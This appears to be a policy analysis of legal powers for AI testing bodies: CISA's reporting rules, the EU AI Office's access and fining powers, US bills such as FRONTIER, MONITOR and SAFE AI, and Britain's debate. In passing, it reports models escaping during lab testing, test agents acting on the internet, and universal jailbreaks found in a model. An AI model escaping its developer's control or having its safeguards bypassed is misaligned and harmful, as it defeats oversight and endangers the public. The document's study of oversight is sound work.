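Companies feared that the government would treat the victims of an attack as suspects. Some people also worried that CISA would hear less from its partners once it could compel them. Congress responded with strong protections for companies that report. No government agency may regulate a company using information obtained solely from such a report, and nobody may use the report as evidence in court. A company that waits for a subpoena from CISA can lose much of this protection, because CISA may pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators. The protections encourage reporting in roughly the way the FAA does for pilots who report to NASA. An access duty for AI developers could likewise protect those that share information and put those that withhold it at risk of losing that protection.

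CISA's first subpoena power did not drive its partners away. In August 2021 CISA started a joint program for planning cyber defenses, and its first members included Microsoft, Google Cloud, AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The last three are internet providers, so they could receive such a subpoena. However, the subpoena requires them to give only a customer's name, so their willingness to join is weak evidence of how they would react to a demand for their own secrets.

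The reporting duty would be a better test, but it had not begun more than four years after the law passed. CISA's proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies' main objections were that the rule would cover too many of them, overwhelm CISA with reports of minor incidents, overlap with other reporting rules and collect sensitive information from victims.

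CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the CIRCIA reporting rule and set a new target of May 2026, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. A gap in the department's funding then forced it to postpone public meetings planned for March and April. It held them in June, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). On September 21, Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) still described the rule as unfinished.

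The CISA example therefore doesn't show whether compulsory reporting destroys cooperation. Even a fall in voluntary sharing would be hard to interpret, because a separate law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats expired on October 1, 2025. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until January 30, 2026. A company that stopped sharing in October might have been worried about lawsuits rather than CISA's new powers.

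The long delay shows people drafting AI laws that a legal power that depends on a later rule can remain unusable for years while companies argue over its scope. The problem should be smaller for frontier AI, where the rule might cover ten developers instead of 300,000 organizations. Another difference is that CISA deals mostly with victims, who often want the government's help, whereas a developer about to launch a model may want only to finish the test quickly.

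### What the EU AI Office may do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

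*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers of the Office that escalate from requesting documents to recalling a model. The current legal text (European Commission, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*) sets different conditions for each power.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Demand documents and information | A need to check compliance |
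| Evaluations | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; new safeguards require a serious concern arising from an evaluation |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, which can include refusing documents or access |

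A 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph. California's maximum fine is a tiny fraction of that. The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The EU's detailed access rules go further than anything NIST has announced. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission request the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. This would be very useful to a government that wants to keep dangerous test questions secret.

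The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case if it sees an apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2026 start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the law also gave the AI Office authority over AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, along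 with new investigatory powers.

### The office's first four months

Before August, EU officials depended on developers' goodwill, much as their American and British counterparts did. In March, an official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the training data summaries that the law already required (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new GPT-5.5 model, but Anthropic had not agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). A spokesperson warned that the Commission would obtain Mythos if necessary once its powers began (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

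The EU apparently did not have to compel access. By September, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission would not say whether the pressure had produced the agreement. The threat of compulsion may well have helped, but Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the EU's powers applied. The American export restrictions on Mythos 5 that month may also explain part of the delay.

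The AI Office first used its formal powers on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers a document headed "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

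In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, though these may have been part of the August batch. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The legal right matters here because the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading reply, whereas CAISI could only ask again if it found an answer inadequate.

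The companies may still dispute whether the AI Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. The Act's definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that stem from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission also has a stronger case if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe.

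No compulsory evaluation, recall or fine seems to have become public by early December. In September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office's "first tool of choice" remains a technical discussion with the developer (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

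Four months is a short time for a major case. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under a similar law for online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has shown that it will use its right to documents, but it is not yet clear what happens when a developer resists a compulsory test.

### Technical capacity and access before release

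The AI Office had more than 140 employees in the spring of 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the people in that unit have technical backgrounds. The Next Web reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office can also call on 60 independent scientists and a lead adviser from Oxford. Even so, reading the answers of more than 30 companies and testing their best models would be a lot of work for a team of about 40. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

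A legal right to a model's weights is of little use without people who know what to do with them. AISI has a far better public record of technical work than the AI Office, including the Zero Energy cyber range and months of attacks on OpenAI's safeguards. CAISI has also completed dozens of evaluations, on a much smaller budget than AISI's. The AI Office does not seem to have published a comparable test of any frontier model, but it can get help from other EU bodies. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA and the Commission's research center are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones.

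The EU also seems to get models later. AISI, a British body with no right of access, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3. ENISA, an EU agency whose parent institutions could demand access, received it about a week afterward.

The law explains part of the difference. Because the definition excludes models still in development, it is doubtful that the Commission can demand one before it goes on sale. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* similarly questioned whether the EU had any authority over Mythos. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and those that signed the EU's code of practice must complete a risk assessment before releasing such a model in Europe. The Commission may therefore know that a model is coming and receive documents about it, but have no clear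 right to test it before release.

Formal procedures also take time. Suppose the office gives a developer two weeks to supply documents, spends a week deciding they are insufficient, and then gives the developer two more weeks to provide access. Testing would start five weeks after the first letter, and by then the developer might have released another important model. The office can skip the request for documents when it investigates a systemic risk, but it must still consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. A voluntary agreement that already provides for access could be much faster, as long as the developer keeps to it.

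The AI Office is the closest of the three comparisons because it deals with the same companies and models as CAISI and AISI. It shows that a government can claim deep access and the power to fine leading developers without their immediately breaking off contact. This is partly because the EU is a large market they would not want to lose. A smaller country with the same powers might find them less willing to cooperate.

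The office's record is not yet enough to determine whether developers admit fewer problems to a tester that can punish them, because the larger companies were already reluctant to share information before August. Also, the best-documented access to unusually dangerous models went to ENISA, which cannot fine AI developers but supports the Commission, which can.

Even complete access to a model would leave some important questions unanswered. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office cannot see why a developer considered one test conclusive or decided to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make developers disclose them without dictating what they choose. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Officials could then watch developers make these decisions,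 but engineers might speak less freely with them because the officials' employer can fine the company.

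## Proposals to give testing institutes legal authority

The EU gave one office strong access and enforcement powers. American and British lawmakers could grant fewer powers or divide them among several bodies. Each power addresses a different weakness of voluntary testing, so a law that grants the wrong one could burden developers without helping testers.

### Options in order of strength

The mildest option is to establish an institute permanently in law but give it no power over developers. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 would do this for CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a longstanding bipartisan measure under which the commerce secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. The secretary could then no longer change CAISI's main tasks by announcement, as Howard Lutnick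 did in 2025. But the secretary could still choose an obliging director, and CAISI could still withhold its reports unless the law required it to publish them.

This option would place no burden on developers, but it would not give CAISI access to any model a developer wanted to withhold. A larger budget might make more difference. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft that incorporates text from the CAISI bill, would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its current allocation, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

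Congress could also give CAISI new tasks. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct it to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The companies hold the best evidence, so the task would be much easier if CAISI also had a right to it.

A stronger measure would be a legal duty to give testers access to models. It would cover developers that never sign an agreement and those that deliver their models after launch. To be useful, the duty would need to settle terms that current agreements keep private. It would define release as the first use by outsiders, guarantee testers a minimum number of days, and entitle them to versions without safeguards. In return, developers could fairly ask for strict containment rules, given what AISI's test agents did on the internet in July. The duty would not govern what happens after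 testing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though AISI had access to it and found universal jailbreaks in every round.

A duty to supply information would cover what testing cannot reveal, such as how a company trained its model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would, for example, require developers to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model and tell an under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

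Internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company sees it. In a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee on November 30, AISI warned that companies are now using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A duty that begins at release would not cover this internal use. An information duty also has drawbacks. Engineers may write fewer notes if they expect the government to read them, and the government would have another large collection of secrets to protect.

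Required testing before release goes further than an access duty because the launch has to wait for the test. Under an access duty alone, a developer could hand over its model two weeks before release and launch on schedule, even if the testers hadn't finished. The drawback of required testing is delay, which depends on how many testers the government employs. Also, if the law requires only that a model be tested, a developer could comply even if the model did very badly.

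Only the power to block a release can stop a developer that sees a serious finding and decides to launch anyway. That power is also the most likely to make engineers careful about what they admit, and a mistake in using it is expensive. Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales over a bypass it considered minor. But the US government can already stop some releases through export controls, so a new law could make its power narrower and more predictable as well as stronger.

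### The American bills

None of the American proposals was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act developed from the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

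| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Penalties | Role of CAISI or Commerce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private verifiers | Probably a court, if an attorney general asks | Fines of $1 million to $3 million | CAISI decides how much risk is acceptable | Discussion draft, June 4 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | An under secretary licenses the verifiers | Introduced July 23, since revised |
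| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Commerce, by refusing approval | No release without approval | The new regulator runs a licensing system | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The June draft would give CAISI more influence than its description as a voluntary standards center suggests. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes CAISI's task as making voluntary standards and guidelines. But according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the draft, verification would be mandatory for the most powerful models, and CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, security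 agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. CAISI would therefore write a standard that developers had to meet, while others would test the models and bring cases to court.

The FRONTIER Act came out seven weeks later with the draft's provisions on frontier models. The July version had Republican and Democratic sponsors and let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The daily penalty makes the bill's reporting duties much harder for developers to ignore than California's. A developer that violated one duty for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally a sponsor.

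The proposals differ most in what would happen when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before release, so unresolved doubts could keep a model off the market. Under the June draft, a verifier would have to find the product too dangerous and an attorney general would have to go to court, so a model would probably stay on the market despite such doubts. For example, a licensing official worried by AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 could have held the model back and asked OpenAI for more evidence, whereas an attorney general would have had to convince a judge.

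Anthropic has proposed a still higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, since Commerce suspended Fable 5 without publicly showing such a risk, but the bill's effect would depend largely on whether the government could still use export controls.

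The word "imminent" would be a particular problem for a testing institute, because a test can show that a model gives expert help with a pathogen but not that somebody is about to ask for it. CAISI could find a very dangerous ability and still be unable to show that the legal threshold had been met.

The SAFE AI draft is the most ambitious of the American texts. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. States could adopt stronger protections, and the secretary's emergency power would cover only serious and immediate dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline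 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft's timetable is odd, however, because the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. A developer that released an important model every two months would release nine in that time. Until the other measures took effect, the secretary would have a new power to stop models but not the new testing meant to show when to use it. That is uncomfortably close to what happened to Anthropic in June. Congress could avoid this by starting the testing and reporting duties first, at least for the handful of developers that CAISI already works with.

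The other main dispute has been over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that this provision made it harmful overall. The July version of FRONTIER would have preempted only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so developers could no longer expect relief from state laws in exchange for federal testing and may oppose the bills more strongly.

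These proposals are far from becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Schiff introduced MONITOR a month before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when bills that have not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In March his administration said that Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). The administration has since become much more willing to intervene, though mostly through officials it can direct.

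### Private verifiers

Every text in the table except the SAFE AI draft relies on private or independent verifiers. Supporters hope that a market will produce better testing than a government laboratory could. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms can also offer salaries closer to what AI developers pay.

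But the market would be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. A verifier with two clients could hardly afford to lose one. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rules out bonuses for favorable findings, but an evaluator could still expect criticism of a model to lose it next year's contract. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the verifier for each model and paying it from fees collected from all developers.

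Private verifiers would also struggle to replace CAISI's classified work, since few will have access to secrets about nuclear or biological weapons. CAISI itself might get less practice at testing, even as its authority over testing grew, because it would move from attacking models to supervising the people who do. That would be bad for a measurement laboratory whose standards are supposed to rest on technical experience. CAISI could avoid this by keeping a right to test a few models itself each year and comparing its results with the verifiers'.

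The White House has begun to seek private audits without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers comply, lawmakers will soon have some evidence about whether enough good auditors exist.

### Britain's debate about acting alone

In September, the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, mostly to protect people from discrimination, loss of privacy and harms for which they could not get redress. On September 23, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

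*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account, reports that in October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause seems to require companies to provide access while giving ministers wide discretion over when to demand it. A minister could adapt such a power quickly to new technology, but developers would have little idea what to expect, and a later minister could leave it unused.

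The business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in mid-October that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). In its own report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It listed these and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps, so Parliament could guarantee access before release without creating that power.

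The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights. Requiring testing before these releases is sensible. The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator and that the voluntary cooperation its work relies on needs protection. Both points favor giving any power to halt a model to a regulator separate from AISI.

On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. Reynolds told the BBC it "would be counterproductive" if a British law led the country to lose access to them (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). A week earlier, the government had said it would seek international agreement first, using Britain's 2027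 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

Reynolds's objection is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless the government sees that clause as a reserve power it hopes never to use. It is also stronger against some laws than others. Suppose that a developer sells each model for 60 days before replacing it, and that a British law delays the British launch by 14 days for testing. The law would cost the developer at most

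14 ÷ 60 ≈ 23%

of its British sales of that model, while leaving the market would cost it all of them. A developer that cared only about sales would accept the delay. It might still leave if it feared a leak, or if it expected 20 other countries to copy the law and each demand its own test. A licensing system that could refuse a model altogether would give it a better reason to stay away.

Supporters of a law can point out that Britain already lost access to new models in September, even though it had no such law. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July another Commons committee concluded from American restrictions that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. Developers also still deal with the EU, which suggests that legal powers alone don't drive them away, although Britain is a much smaller market.

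Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control a model that an American company never offers in Britain. The business committee itself notes that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach. An international agreement would be better if Britain could get one, particularly if countries accepted each other's test results and spared developers 20 separate reviews. However, G20 countries have different views of AI, and the group's agreements are usually not binding. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access now and let AISI accept a trusted foreign test instead, which would give developers a reason to support mutual recognition.

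### Whether the testers should also enforce

If lawmakers create a power to block releases, they have to decide whether to give it to the testers. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to putting testing and blocking in one body, because CAISI could set limits that companies had to obey and the secretary it reports to could stop their releases. CAISI would then no longer be a non-regulatory body.

Having a single body both test models and enforce rules has advantages. The people who ran a test know its weaknesses best and would not have to explain them to a second set of officials days before a launch. Governments also have trouble hiring AI experts, and two bodies would compete for the same few. The EU AI Office gets these benefits by combining the roles, which may be part of the reason it does so.

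The usual argument for separating testing from regulation is candor, which the Tony Blair Institute relied on when it opposed making AISI a regulator. A less discussed argument is that officials who have blocked a product have a reason to defend the test behind the decision, even if the test turns out to be flawed, while testers who made no decision can more easily admit that a result was inconclusive. This may be the better reason for a standards body to stay out of enforcement, because its main asset is that people believe its measurements.

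Separating the testing institute from the regulator achieves little if the institute passes on every finding, because developers would then treat its testers as the regulator's investigators. But if the institute passes on nothing, the regulator would have no evidence. The law could instead treat the results of compulsory tests differently from faults that a developer's engineers report themselves. The regulator could use the test results in full. If engineers reported a fault, the regulator could require a repair or, in a grave emergency, stop the model, but could not fine the company for the fault. This would still protect the public, and a developer would lose less by being honest. American law already gives roughly the same protection to pilots who report their own mistakes.

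The case for keeping legal powers separate from testing is much weaker for the power to demand access than for the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena manufacturers and still work alongside their engineers. AISI could probably also hold a right of access without much damage to its relationships with developers. Or a regulator could order access on AISI's behalf, as the Ada Lovelace Institute prefers, so that AISI never had to threaten anyone. In either case, developers would need to hand over the model only once, which limits the risk of a leak.

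Separating the testing institute from the regulator would be less convincing in the United States than in Britain, because CAISI is in the Commerce Department and all three current proposals would put the new regulator there too. A developer might see two offices under one secretary as a single body. Congress could give the regulator a fixed-term head whom the president could not easily dismiss, although recent court decisions have made such protections less secure. It would be simpler to write the limits on sharing information into the statute, so that they also bind the secretary.

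Supporters of legislation reply to worries about trust that a tester is better off seeing every important model, even if developers are somewhat less candid with it. ARI (2026), writing to Senate leaders with a large group of other organizations, argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." Trading candor for access is worthwhile if developers currently withhold their riskiest models, but not if they already submit nearly all of them and tell the testers a lot. The secrecy of the current agreements makes it hard to know which is true, and that is a reason to require CAISI and AISI to publish how often developers refuse.

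### Staff, delay and secrecy

A testing requirement without enough testers would either delay models or become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models. CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month. If five developers each released an important model every 60 days, CAISI would receive 2.5 models a month and have a backlog of six after a year. The last of those six would wait about three months. CAISI's capacity for unreleased American models must be lower than two a month, because some of its evaluations covered Chinese models that were already public.

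The same shortage exists today, but under a voluntary system it leaves some models untested. A legal requirement would make the shortage visible and give developers a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. Lawmakers could also limit the delay by exempting minor updates, charging developers fees to pay for staff, or setting a deadline after which a developer could launch unless the regulator objected. American drug companies, for example, can begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration stops them. With a deadline, an overworked tester might let a model through without examining it properly, so the law should also require the tester to disclose when that happens.

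Writing the detailed rules also takes time, as CISA's unfinished rule on reporting cyberattacks shows. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a narrow bill that delegates technical details, including thresholds and the terms of model access, so that officials can update them as the technology changes. This flexibility is valuable, but the law itself should include a basic duty to provide access, with default terms that apply until officials replace them.

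Some developers and officials worry that a formal legal process would expose secrets, since a company that challenges a decision in court would want to see the evidence. Courts already handle classified information and trade secrets in closed hearings, though slowly and at some expense. The July FRONTIER bill would let developers redact their published reports to protect security, safety and trade secrets. These exceptions are necessary, but a developer could use them to hide an embarrassing result, so an official with access to the full report should check the redactions.

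Supporters of a law can also reply that it would reduce secrecy. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does under an unreleased framework. A statute would at least make public which models the government reviews, who makes the decision, and how a developer can appeal.
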